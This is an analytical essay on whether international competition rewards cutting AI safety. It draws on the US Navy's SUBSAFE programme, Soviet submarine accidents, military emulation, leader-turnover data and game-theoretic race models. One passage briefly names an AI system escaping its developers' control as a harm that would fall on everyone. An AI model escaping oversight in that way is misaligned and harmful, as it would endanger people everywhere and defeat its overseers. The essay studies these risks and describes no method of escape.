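The American record began with the loss of USS Thresher, the first of a new class of submarines that were fast, quiet and able to dive deeper than their predecessors. On 10 April 1963 it sank on a test dive in the Atlantic, killing all 129 people aboard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 what the Navy believes happened (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). A pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the system that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

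Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the suspect kind. During its last shipyard stay, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the testing not delay the ship. About 14 per cent of those tested were substandard. At that rate, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 bad joints. The navy that later became the model of caution was plainly cutting safety. According to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, investigators found that American builders had been working to two standards, a very exacting one for the reactor and a looser one for the rest of the boat.

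The exact cause is still in dispute. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, notes that underwater microphones should have picked up the noise of a leak at that depth, but they recorded none. Something other than flooding may have stopped the reactor. Without waiting to settle the cause, the Navy immediately limited how deep any of its submarines could dive, and within two months it set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE.

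SUBSAFE covers whatever keeps water out of a submarine and lets it return to the surface. Its central rule is that there must be proof the work was done well. Workers sign for each weld and test, and the Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. It will not certify a boat without these records, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan put it. Only a separate engineering authority can waive a technical requirement, so the managers responsible for cost and schedule have to ask it for a waiver. A third office audits the work.

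Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, or one every three years. It has since lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which the SUBSAFE safety programme had not certified. The comparison somewhat overstates the programme's effect, because the earlier losses included boats with petrol engines and others that sank after collisions. American submarines also continued to have smaller accidents. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sunk Nuclear Subs Stir Global Worries Of Ocean Pollution* reported that an antinuclear group had counted at least 1,445 mishaps of varying severity between 1969 and 1989. A review in the mid-1980s found that years of success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals.

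The Soviet fleet had worse accidents. In July 1961 a reactor on the submarine K-19 lost its coolant in the North Atlantic. Crewmen went into the reactor compartment to weld a makeshift cooling system, and eight of them died of radiation within about three weeks. Ølgaard (1996), in *Accidents in Nuclear Ships*, collected reports of 61 events, excluded those he found unbelievable or too vague, and compared the rest with the number of years each side's naval reactors had operated.

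| Up to 1994 | Soviet Union and Russia | United States, Britain and France |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor-years | 7,700 | 4,100 |
| Severe accidents | 20 | 3 |
| Severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Reactor accidents | 16 | 0 |

By this measure, severe accidents were three to four times as common on the Soviet side. Most Soviet submarines had two reactors and Western ones had one, so the gap per submarine was wider, perhaps close to seven times. Counting per submarine seems fairer for fires, which don't depend on the number of reactors and which destroyed three Soviet submarines. The difference in reactor accidents is too large to be luck, since at the Soviet rate the Western fleets would have had eight or nine such accidents.

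Secrecy makes all these figures uncertain. Ølgaard warns that the US Navy may have been better at avoiding publicity, and some of the Soviet reports may be wrong. But the sources broadly agree. Alimov (2003), in *Bellona Demands Declassification of Accidents Aboard Soviet Submarines*, says at least 15 Soviet submarines had reactor accidents between 1961 and 1985. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Subs*, the head of the American naval reactor programme told Congress in 1990 that the Soviets had had "real reactor accidents".

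The more careful US Navy did lose ground in numbers, as the Soviet Union built more nuclear vessels than all other countries together. The Soviet Union also took technical risks that the Americans declined. The US Navy tried a reactor cooled by liquid metal in one submarine, Seawolf, and replaced the reactor within a few years. Soviet designers continued with liquid metal and produced the Alfa class, which could travel at more than 40 knots, faster than any American submarine. Four of the nine Soviet accidents in which a reactor lost its cooling involved liquid-metal reactors.

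On the other hand, American submarines were quieter for most of the Cold War, and the submarine that hears the other first has an enormous advantage. Soviet designers narrowed the gap only in the 1980s. The United States accepted a smaller and slower fleet and was still at least the Soviet Union's equal under water. Part of the reason may be that the habits that help people find bad welds also help them find noisy pumps.

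Accidents did not remove the less careful navy either. The loss of K-219 in October 1986 had few political consequences, according to EBSCO's account, because Chernobyl and the liberalisation of Soviet society overshadowed it. Submarine accidents had very little to do with the Soviet Union's breakup five years later. The navy survived under Russia, which took over the fleet and most of its officers. In 2000 it lost the Kursk with all 118 men aboard.

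We can't estimate how often caution makes a state lose its position from one pair of rivals. Although the cautious United States outlasted the reckless Soviet Union, it would be wrong to credit submarine safety. The United States was much richer, which made both safety and quiet machinery easier to afford, and we can't know how the Cold War would have gone with a more careful Soviet navy. But the American example does show that a great power can add years of inspections and paperwork to a military technology during an arms race without losing the race.

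It also shows caution spreading without any selection among states. The Americans changed after one loss because they investigated it. A court of inquiry produced 166 findings of fact, and the Navy was testifying before Congress eleven weeks after the sinking. Soviet officials had more accidents to learn from but kept them secret. Alimov reports that in 2003 the journalist Grigory Pasko was still going to court to make the Russian defence ministry release information about accidents from the 1960s.

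### Where the harm falls

When a submarine sinks, the navy that built it bears most of the loss. Nobody thought that a careless Soviet crew could sink the American fleet. Ølgaard concludes that accidents on nuclear ships could be terrible for the crew but had little effect on the wider environment. Even when a reactor released radioactivity during refuelling, the effects seemed to stay within about ten kilometres. Naval reactors are about a thirtieth as powerful as the one at Chernobyl. There was some disagreement about the longer term. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Komsomolets* records that, after the Soviet submarine of that name sank in 1989, the retired American admiral Eugene Carroll warned that seawater would eventually corrode the reactor and spread contamination.

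It matters which states an accident harms, because selection responds only to differences between states. An accident that weakens only the state responsible makes recklessness less successful, but one that destroys everyone equally gives no state an advantage.

The death-rate gap makes this exact. Let b be the yearly risk of death that every state faces anyway, and let a be the amount by which speed lowers that risk for a reckless state. Each reckless state's accidents have a yearly chance m of destroying the state itself and a chance n of destroying any given other state. If R states are reckless, then, as long as the risks are small,

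cautious death rate = b + R × n

reckless death rate = b − a + m + (R − 1) × n

death-rate gap = a − (m − n)

Cautious and reckless states are both exposed to accidents from all R reckless states, but a reckless state is itself one of the R. Their risk from accidents therefore differs only by how much more an accident harms the state that causes it than it harms any other state.

Suppose speed lowers a state's yearly risk of death by half a percentage point, and a reckless state has a 1 per cent yearly chance of destroying itself by accident. If its accidents hurt nobody else, its yearly risk of death is 0.5 points higher than a cautious state's, and caution spreads. If its accidents also have a 1 per cent yearly chance of destroying each other state, its risk is 0.5 points lower than a cautious state's, and recklessness spreads as fast as it would if accidents never happened. With ten reckless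 states, every country would then face a risk of roughly 10 per cent a year from accidents, and selection would still favour recklessness. If an accident hurts other countries more than the one that caused it, as when a factory poisons a river just before it crosses the border, recklessness can spread even without any gain in speed.

Harm from AI could fall only on the state that uses it, or it could spread to others. An army whose targeting software fires on its own vehicles suffers the loss itself, and so does a government whose automated tax system collapses. The setback in the basic race model is also private, because it wipes out only the unsafe player's earnings. At the other extreme, an AI system that escapes its developers' control could threaten people everywhere. Many cases would fall in between, like Chernobyl, whose fallout did the most damage inside the Soviet Union but also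 reached Scandinavia.

For private harm, the evolutionary argument may be backwards, because carelessness may be what weakens a state. The argument gets the direction of selection right for shared harm, but selection is too slow to matter, and the first great disaster could end the process before any trend developed. The countries at risk would have good reason to bargain with the careless one long before that. Norway, for example, had no say in how the Soviet navy ran its reactors. When a Soviet submarine's reactor failed near Bear Island in June 1989, the Norwegians sampled the seawater and found little radioactivity.

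## Copying rivals, losing power and losing office

A state can stop being cautious without dying. Its government may copy a careless rival, or voters or generals may replace the leaders who insisted on testing. A state that stays cautious may lose power to a careless one, so its caution matters less to everyone else. Copying, changes of leadership and losses of power all happen far more often than state death, but it isn't obvious that any of them favours recklessness.

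### How armies copied the winner

In October 1806 Napoleon's forces routed the Prussian army in two battles on the same day, at Jena and Auerstedt. Prussia then copied much from the French army. In 1870 Prussia and its German allies defeated France, and France rebuilt its army along Prussian lines. By the 1880s the two armies had copied each other so much that Resende-Santos (2007), in *Arms and States in Nineteenth-Century South America*, finds it hard to say which features were French and which were Prussian.

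Argentina, Brazil and Chile had taken no part in these wars, yet they copied the two armies too. They had admired the French army until 1870 and turned to the Prussian one after its victory. Chile hired its first German instructors in 1885, shortly after beating Bolivia and Peru, so it was not reacting to a defeat. According to a review quoted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), Resende-Santos's book shows how much each of the three governments feared the other two. That fear made them want better armies, and they looked to events in Europe to decide which army to copy. Brazil hired a French mission in 1919, just after Germany had lost the First World War.

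In 1993, the political scientist Barry Posen gave a similar account of nationalism. Revolutionary France could field huge armies because its citizens were willing to fight for the nation. Rival governments, including some that hated the revolution, began teaching their own people patriotism and basic literacy, which made them better soldiers. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, describes Germany as France's "student" in this respect and adds that a nationalistic Germany then overtook France.

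But armies can become alike without copying each other. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, which uses data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, attributes the huge armies of the nineteenth century to railways, which could move and supply far more men. It finds little sign that the French Revolution changed how many men states mobilised. Similarly, if several armies get access to the same commercial AI models in the same month, they may all independently drop the same tests.

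### Whether a government could learn recklessness from a rival

Copying favours recklessness only if governments can work out that recklessness benefits them. Sharman, the political scientist who attacked the selection argument for states, doubts that they usually can. He thinks learning can have the same effect as selection only if governments get frequent feedback, their environment changes slowly, they can tell what caused what, they have strong incentives to get the answer right, and they can carry out reforms.

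Frequent wars gave early modern kings plenty of feedback on their military choices. Spruyt (2007), in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, notes that many of the great powers were continuously at war or on a war footing between 1500 and 1700. A ruler whose walls collapsed under cannon fire learned that he needed a different design. By contrast, the armies of the United States and China last fought each other in 1953. Smaller wars, such as the one in Ukraine, show how drones and targeting software perform, but there are too few to reveal whether skipping tests helps. If skipping tests raised a state's chance of winning a war from 50 to 60 per cent, an observer would need nearly 200 wars to have a good chance of distinguishing the effect from luck.

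A lesson from one war must also still apply in the next. The Pentagon wants its forces to have new commercial models within 30 days of release. If analysts in Beijing took two years to establish that the Americans had gained by skipping tests on one model, the Americans would by then be using other models with other faults.

The causes of even a clear victory are hard to identify. Prussia had conscription and a general staff in 1870, but it also had better artillery and more men in the field. Foreign admirers couldn't tell which of these had mattered, so they copied a good deal that had nothing to do with winning, such as the Prussian-style helmets that cadets at Chile's military academy still wear on parade. A government that studies a successful AI power will see its data centres, its drones and perhaps the number of engineers it trains, but not the tests it skipped. It may therefore copy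 the spending without changing its own testing rules.

Sharman's central argument is that without a real threat of elimination, we can't assume states have enough incentive to learn from their rivals. People who concede that states rarely die often say that such learning still leads states to behave as selection by death would have made them behave. But a government can ignore a better method for decades, as Mobutu's did in Zaire, without facing the bankruptcy that a firm may face.

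Sharman is right that states need a motive to learn, but they don't seem to need the threat of elimination. Prussia lost about half its territory after its defeat by Napoleon, and France in 1871 had to give up Alsace and part of Lorraine and pay five billion francs. Both states survived and reformed thoroughly. The prospect of losing a war over Taiwan would probably be enough to motivate the United States and China. Sharman's point applies better to the many countries that expect no serious war, but few of those are building advanced AI.

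Governments can fail to carry out reforms they want. Russia tried to reform its armed forces in 1992, 1997 and 2003 without changing them fundamentally, and *From Offsetting to Emulation* (Dall'Agnol, 2022) examines why the reform that began in 2008 succeeded. Cutting AI safety is easier than copying most military practices, because a minister can waive a test with a signature, while building a general staff takes a generation of officers. Restoring the tests is harder than waiving them, because the testers will have taken other jobs.

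So by Sharman's conditions, states are mostly badly placed to learn recklessness from a rival. They are often better placed to learn caution from their own accidents, as the US Navy did in peacetime after it lost the submarine Thresher. Armies that use AI in exercises will find many faults in the same way, while the military benefit of having hurried may not be visible until a war.

This depends on accidents being fairly common. If a reckless programme has a 1 per cent chance each year of a terrible accident, there is a 90 per cent chance that a decade will pass without one. An official looking back on that decade will see extra speed and no accident. Officials therefore learn caution from frequent small failures, but when failures are rare and large, recklessness can look sensible until the first one happens. Commercial AI adds to the problem because its benefits show up quickly, in sales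 and growth figures that any foreign government can read.

### Copying for prestige

Alexander Wendt, another political scientist, is more confident than Sharman that states imitate each other. In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), he agrees that selection by death matters little today. He thinks it may have mattered a great deal in the distant past, and cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC and has about 200 now. But he argues that survival has become easy for modern states, mainly because they recognise each other's right to exist. Imitation can also work much faster than selection by death, since an idea can spread within a single generation once people see it succeed.

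In Wendt's account, states copy those they regard as successful even when they aren't in danger, and success can mean prestige as well as power or wealth. He cites research by the sociologist John Meyer and colleagues, who found that states rapidly became more alike in the late twentieth century although their survival didn't depend on it.

Fear and prestige are often hard to separate as motives for buying weapons. In 1907 Brazil ordered two dreadnoughts, the largest and most expensive warships of the time. Argentina ordered two to keep up, and Chile followed. The ships never fought each other. A government could defend the purchase as a precaution against its neighbours, but owning dreadnoughts also marked a country as a serious power. Few countries outside Europe had any.

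States copy one another for prestige, so they copy more than we would expect from Sharman's conditions. The practices that spread are the ones governments admire, which may not be the ones that work. Wendt observes that conquering other states was once glorious and now makes a state a pariah. Caution can also become fashionable. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and within about a year the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea had institutes of their own. The fashion changed in 2025, although nobody had shown by then that untested systems worked better. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

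Who goes first also matters a great deal. Wendt remarks that two converts among 200 states won't change the system unless they are its only superpowers, in which case others may follow. In the race model with a hundred players, every player is equally likely to serve as an example. Most real governments watch the United States and China far more closely than they watch a small state such as Uruguay. If both superpowers dropped their safety rules, the rest could follow faster than the model implies, and just as fast if the two agreed on strict ones.

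### Losing power without dying

A cautious state that copies nobody may still grow more slowly than its rivals. Rendall builds a theory of great powers on this possibility. Survival is easy, he says, since countries as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea manage it, but remaining a great power is hard. He therefore measures a state's success by the influence it can expect to have, and he gives large states more weight than small ones, much as an economist studying shops would give Walmart more weight than a corner shop. (The "reckless states" of his title are aggressive ones that start risky wars.)

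His main example contrasts Sweden with Prussia. Sweden was a great power in the seventeenth century, then dropped out of the competition and had about three centuries of relative peace. Prussia kept competing, became the core of a united Germany, made two bids to dominate Europe, and ended up partitioned. Sweden chose better if the aim was security, but Prussia did far more to shape European politics, and other states copied its army. German leaders understood the choice. During the 1911 crisis over Morocco, the general Helmuth von Moltke complained that if Germany backed down, it might as well "make money without interference and develop into ninnies".

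Selection by growth happens when states with one kind of behaviour gain power faster than the others. Suppose a cautious and a reckless state start out equally strong, and their power grows by 2 and 4 per cent a year respectively. After ten years the cautious state's share of their combined power has fallen from 50 to 45 per cent. Average caution, weighted by power, has therefore fallen slightly, even though neither state has died or changed its policy.

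The size of the effect depends on the difference between the two growth rates and on how long it lasts.

| Reckless state's extra growth per year | Years until it is twice as strong | Years until it is ten times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 69 | 230 |
| 5 percentage points | 14 | 46 |
| 10 percentage points | 7 | 23 |

A growth advantage of 5 percentage points a year would be very large by historical standards. China's economy grew six or seven points a year faster than the American one for about three decades after 1980, but it started poor and could adopt existing technology from elsewhere. Cutting AI safety would have to give a state nearly as large an advantage for well over a decade to make it twice as strong as a rival that started out equal.

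Skipping tests often gives a state a head start without making it grow any faster. In the example of the targeting software, the careful army gets its system nine months later. If it develops the next system while testing the current one, it stays nine months behind. If it stops development until each test is finished, the delays add up. If a system takes 27 months to build and nine to test, after nine years the reckless army has finished its fourth system and the careful army its third. Anthropic is delaying development in this way by postponing its next training run, though it has done so only once so far.

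The value of a nine-month lead depends on how fast the technology improves. If the military usefulness of AI doubles every year, the reckless army's systems are about 1.7 times as good as the cautious army's. If AI provides a tenth of the cautious army's strength and the two are otherwise equal, the reckless army is only about 7 per cent stronger overall. If AI provides half of it, the reckless army is 34 per cent stronger, which could decide a war. These figures assume that the reckless army's systems work. Its advantage shrinks if soldiers don't trust the systems or if the systems have to go back for repair.

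A state can also gain influence in the short run by methods that reduce its influence later. Rendall thinks extreme nationalism helped Germany and Japan mobilise in the 1930s, then united most of the other great powers against them. Carelessness with AI is less likely than an invasion to provoke a hostile alliance, but allies might refuse to connect their networks to a partner's untested systems.

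Wealth can offset the competitive disadvantage of caution, and Rendall draws a comparison with firms that are owned and run by their workers. These firms put more weight on keeping people employed than on profit, and they may put more weight on safety at work. The Marxist Rosa Luxemburg predicted that they would have to adopt the same harsh methods as other firms or go broke. They are in fact rare, but Rendall cites evidence that this is because people seldom start them. They don't seem to fail more often or be less productive than ordinary firms. One explanation is that people who share in the earnings work harder, need less supervision and share more information with each other.

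Rendall sees the same thing in the Cold War. The Soviet Union competed harder but had a smaller economy, so the Western democracies did not need to compete as hard. If caution reduces a state's military strength by a tenth, an economy one ninth larger makes up for it, and the American economy was roughly twice the size of the Soviet one. A larger economy can protect a rich, cautious state against a poorer, reckless one, but neither side has that advantage when their economies are similar in size, as those of the United States and China roughly are today.

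### How leaders lose office

Leaders leave office far more often than states die. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, collected data on 2,130 leaders from 164 countries who held power between 1919 and 2003. Dividing his counts by 10,938 leader-years, one for each calendar year each leader spent in power, gives yearly rates.

| How leaders left office, 1919–2003 | Number | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
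| By the normal rules of their country | 1,319 | 12% |
| Irregularly, for example in a coup or revolt | 478 | 4.4% |
| Illness or natural death | 177 | 1.6% |

The total is about 18 per cent a year, more than twice the closure rate of American firms and several hundred times the rate of violent state death since 1945. If leaders lost office for being cautious, caution could disappear quickly.

Elections can end safety policies. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful AI models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025. Very few Americans had voted on that question; prices and immigration mattered much more in the campaign, and the safety policy changed along with many others. A different result in a few states would have kept the order in place. This kind of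 turnover changes policy often but doesn't push it steadily toward stricter or looser safety rules.

Wars are the best test of whether leaders face steady pressure to keep up with rivals, because falling behind militarily should hurt a leader most when the country loses a war. Goemans compared leaders who had won, lost or avoided conflicts. Defeat did not significantly change a leader's chance of losing office by regular means, such as an election, but it made a coup or other irregular removal more likely. Victory helped leaders little. Winston Churchill in 1945 and George H. W. Bush in 1992 both lost elections after winning wars, and Goemans attributes these losses to voters' doubts about their handling of the economy.

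Leaders' fates after losing office differ greatly depending on how they left. Of those who left in the normal way, 92 per cent suffered no punishment within a year. Of those removed irregularly, 41 per cent went into exile, 22 per cent went to prison and 18 per cent were killed. In a later article with Alexandre Debs, *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Goemans found that the outcome of a war has relatively little effect on whether democratic leaders stay in office, and that they fare relatively well after losing it.

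If voters don't reliably punish leaders for losing a war, they are unlikely to punish them for nine months of extra testing, which most voters will never hear about. They don't reward it much either. In 2009 Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra reported that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on disaster preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about fifteen dollars of later damage. A politician who pays for testing has the same problem, because voters don't see the accidents it prevents.

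Voters notice accidents, but they may blame the wrong people. In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, after its operator and regulators had played down the danger for years. Naoto Kan, who had been prime minister for nine months when the tsunami struck, announced his resignation that August, partly because of criticism of how he had handled the disaster. At the next general election voters brought back the Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed for nearly all of the plant's forty years. Other issues also mattered in that election, but the result shows no clear penalty for the party that had supervised the plant. An AI accident could likewise bring down a government that had just tightened the rules.

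Rendall is more hopeful about voters. He argues that democratic competition favours leaders who put security before influence, because citizens themselves lose money and lives in wars. Many AI accidents would also harm citizens, so the same logic might favour safety. But people know roughly what they lose in a war, whereas few can judge whether a model has been tested enough.

Armies have more reason than voters to care about military technology, and they can remove a leader by force. Goemans explains that officers do so after a defeat because they fear that reformers will reorganise the army and end their careers, and because a defeated leader has few supporters left to resist them. Bolivian officers overthrew one president during the Chaco War with Paraguay, which Bolivia was losing badly, and another the year after the fighting stopped. Officers reacting to a defeat would blame caution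 if they had lost because their targeting software was still in trials, and haste if the software had fired on their own tanks.

The threat of a coup may push leaders towards recklessness more strongly than coups themselves do. In his earlier book, *War and Punishment*, Goemans argues that democracies and dictatorships tend to get out of wars they are losing, but mixed regimes, which let some groups share power and exclude much of the population, tend to fight on in the hope that their luck will turn. He uses this to explain why German and Russian leaders kept fighting in the First World War after they realised they were losing. They expected severe punishment for any defeat, so a worse defeat could add little to it. A leader in that position might well send an untested weapon to the front, since failure would hardly worsen his situation and success might save him. An American president who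 expects a safe retirement has much less reason to take that risk.

Starting a conflict also seems to protect a leader. Goemans finds that leaders who start one are less likely to lose office, whether by the normal rules or by force, perhaps because they can choose the moment and send disloyal officers to the front. This could help aggressive leaders last longer than peaceful ones, but it doesn't show whether they test their weapons.

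### Governments removed by foreign powers

Of the leaders in Goemans's data who lost office irregularly, foreign forces directly removed 43, or one every two years. That is about 0.4 per cent of leaders a year, roughly ten times the postwar rate of violent state death, though his period includes the Second World War. Weakness matters more for the removal of leaders by foreign powers than for state death. Weak or poor states are the most vulnerable to having a new regime imposed on them, according to a Belfer Center brief on research by Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten. So a foreign power could remove the government of a state that fell far behind, even if the state kept its borders and its seat at the United Nations.

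This is the best support for the evolutionary argument in the record of foreign intervention, but the numbers are small. Even if all 43 leaders had been cautious and no reckless leader had lost office this way, recklessness would take more than five centuries to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of governments. The countries that lead in AI are also neither weak nor poor, and no foreign army has ever removed the government of a state with nuclear weapons.

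Selection also requires the new government to behave like the one that installed it, and imposed governments often don't. In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Downes compiled the cases of imposed regime change from the past two centuries and found that it makes civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely, and doesn't make conflict between the intervening state and its target less likely. According to a review of the book in Responsible Statecraft (2021), the most common method, replacing one leader with another, is also the most likely to fail.

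The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) counts Germany, Italy and Japan after 1945 as successful regime changes, though they took great sacrifice. It contrasts them with Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, where the old regime was easy to remove but hard to replace. The United States drove the Taliban from power in Afghanistan in 2001 and spent twenty years supporting a different government. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, before the last American troops had left.

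## Whether fear of falling behind does the work of selection

State death might be rare because states already do what survival requires. Overhead power lines are dangerous, but few people die from touching them because people take care to avoid them. Similarly, if governments believe that falling behind is fatal, they will keep up and few states will die, so a count of state deaths won't reflect the pressure on all of them.

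Violent state death could be rare because fear of falling behind keeps nearly all states vigilant. Suppose a state that neglects its military technology has a 5 per cent chance of dying violently each year, and a vigilant state has none. If one or two of the world's 200 states were negligent at any time, about 0.04 per cent of states would die violently each year, which is the rate since 1945.

But far more than two states neglect their defences. About twenty have no standing army. At a death rate of 5 per cent a year, a group of that size would lose one member a year on average, but the whole world has had about four violent state deaths in eighty years. Some of the twenty are micro-states that hardly anyone wants to conquer, but Costa Rica has about five million people. It abolished its army in December 1948. Armed exiles invaded from Nicaragua within a fortnight, and again in 1955. The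 Organization of American States intervened both times, and in 1955 the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each.

Costa Rica survived partly because a stronger country kept its own forces ready, so the objection could still hold for great powers, which have no one to protect them. Fear probably does make great powers arm, but it can't explain why state death became so rare after 1945. Governments before then feared conquest at least as much as governments do now and armed heavily against it, yet states died about fifteen times as often. France spent the 1930s fortifying its border and kept one of the largest armies in Europe, but it fell in six weeks. The US Army had only about 190,000 soldiers in 1939, and the United States had time to raise millions more because it had an ocean on either side and a huge industrial economy.

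A defender of the argument can drop the claim that states die if they fall behind, and claim only that governments fear they might, because even a mistaken fear can change what a government does. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) begins with the physicist Edward Teller, who realised in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were flawed, but some worry persisted until the first test in July 1945. The United States had hurried partly because it feared a German bomb. Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one, and Germany surrendered two months before the test.

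A government that fears a rival has a reason to want better weapons, but it has a reason to skip tests only if it thinks an untested weapon will make it stronger. The US Navy feared the Soviet fleet when it introduced its submarine inspections in 1963, and it judged that having submarines return safely was worth the delay.

### Mearsheimer on foolish great powers

In *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), the political scientist John Mearsheimer explained how fear could spread from a few badly run states to all the others. He was criticising Kenneth Waltz, who compared states with firms. By "reckless" Mearsheimer means foolishly aggressive, and he doesn't discuss safety.

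1. If all great powers acted sensibly, they would seldom fight. Attacks rarely pay, because the threatened states join forces against the attacker.
2. Waltz concedes that great powers often act foolishly, usually because domestic politics overrides strategy. Imperial Germany and Imperial Japan both tried to dominate their regions and failed.
3. A sensible state can therefore never be sure that it won't face a powerful and foolish rival.
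4. Threats work less well on such a rival, which may start a war it should expect to lose. Allies may be foolish too and fail to help in time, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union failed to combine against Hitler in the 1930s.
5. The best protection is to be much stronger than anyone else, and this is worth considerable risk, sometimes even a preventive war.
6. The foolish rival feels threatened by all this and becomes more aggressive, which makes the sensible states still more anxious.

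Waltz thought that states should seek only an "appropriate amount of power". Mearsheimer replied that when some rivals are foolish, the appropriate amount is as much as they can get. He applied this to China in 2009, arguing that if Waltz was right about how often states misbehave, it made sense for the United States to pursue risky policies to keep its lead.

Fear of falling behind can lead states to cut safety even if no state dies, copies another or is foolish. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival will attack within ten years. By skipping tests it could get far enough ahead to halve that chance, while adding a 3 per cent chance of an equally terrible accident. Its total risk would fall from 10 to 8 per cent, so a careful government might well cut safety. If the rival reasons the same way, neither gets ahead, the risk of attack returns to 10 per cent,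 and each state faces a total risk of 13 per cent. Both are now worse off than when they started, but neither wants to be the first to return to full testing, because that would give its rival a lead and might raise the risk of attack to 15 per cent.

The example assumes that skipping tests makes a state stronger. Mearsheimer's examples are about armies and alliances, where more power fairly directly means more protection. A government that expects a foolish neighbour to attack has good reason to test its weapons, because it will need them to work.

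His argument should also apply to every pair of great powers all the time, since no government can be certain that a neighbour will never act foolishly. But Britain and France both have nuclear weapons and are 33 kilometres apart, and neither takes risks to get ahead of the other. How much a government fears losing to a particular rival must therefore matter a great deal.

### A model of two states

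Stafford and colleagues include the fear of falling behind in their model and call it enmity. In their draft paper, two states race to use a new technology, and the first to succeed gains a lasting strategic advantage. Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3 and has some chance of rising a level each period. A state can wait or use any version up to its own level. A more capable version is more likely to win, but a version below the state's own level is safer because the state has had time to understand it. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause an accident.

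The race ends when one state wins or causes a disaster that harms both. If both states act in the same period, the one with the more capable version tries first. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and a disaster gives each state −1. Here e is the level of enmity, which lies between 0 and 1, so losing is always better than a disaster. An enmity of 0.6 means a state thinks losing is 60 per cent as bad as a disaster.

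The chances below use the settings from one of their examples, with the leader at level 2 and the laggard at level 1.

| Result of one try | Wins | Causes a disaster | Fails harmlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader uses its best version | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| Leader uses an older version | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Laggard uses its best version | 32% | 18% | 50% |

The leader can choose an older version, accepting a lower chance of winning in exchange for much less danger, but the laggard has no older version, so it can only take the risk or wait.

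Suppose the laggard is sure that it will lose if it waits. Its enmity, e, measures how bad losing would be, on a scale where a disaster counts as 1. If it tries once, it has an 18 per cent chance of a disaster and a 50 per cent chance of failing harmlessly and losing later. The expected harm from trying is 0.18 + 0.5e, which is less than e when e is above 0.36. The laggard therefore waits at an enmity of 0.3 and gambles at 0.6.

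A close race can therefore be safer than an uneven one. If enmity is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance of winning, it takes risks with safety while it is behind. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version of the technology it understands better. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win, it holds off on those risks while behind, and the danger rises when it draws level. Stafford and colleagues think that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed if the United States were developing a new weapon, but that Russia might.

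A leading state that expects the laggard to gamble has its own reason to hurry, because winning ends the race before the laggard can cause a disaster. This reason disappears if an accident harms only the state responsible, but states can still take too much risk to win the prize. Stafford and colleagues cite a figure of more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, when the US military was rushing through new generations of aircraft.

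### Why safer technology can be more dangerous

Safety research can also backfire in this model. If it makes a state's best version less dangerous, the state may start using that version when it would otherwise have waited. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. The table shows this effect in their example with an enmity of 0.3. Where several outcomes are stable, they assume the states settle on the least dangerous one.

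| Risk of a disaster from using one's best version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use an older version if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The laggard waits and the leader uses an older version; both use their best if they draw level | 9% |
| 16% | Both use their best version throughout | 17% |
| 10% | Both use their best version throughout | 11% |

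Safety research that reduced the risk from 22 to 16 per cent would more than quadruple the chance of a disaster. Further improvements help, because by then both states are already using their best versions. At higher enmity, the states use their best versions even when these are more dangerous, so safety research is more likely to reduce the overall risk. Lower enmity never increases the danger in this model, but better safety or a smaller gap can.

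Stafford and colleagues suggest that autonomous weapons could follow this pattern if partial improvements persuade governments to field systems that are still dangerous. But the example assumes that both governments know the exact chance of a disaster and each other's level of knowledge. A real government might not notice a drop from 22 to 16 per cent. The model is some evidence that risk compensation is possible, but weaker evidence that any particular safety research is harmful.

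### Later models

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares races where states know their rivals' capabilities with races where they don't. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance brings a much larger chance of victory. Better information can reduce or increase the danger. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, while states that discover they are almost level may cut safety sharply to win.

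In Stafford and colleagues' model, a government hurries when it fears what will happen if its rival wins. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar trap among firms, which divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the market is large enough, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Suppose success gives a firm a 60 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which it loses 20. On average it loses 2. If it drops out and a rival takes the same gamble, it gives up the chance of gaining 10 but still faces the catastrophe, so on average it loses 8. The firm therefore does better by racing than by dropping out, but it would do better still if no firm raced.

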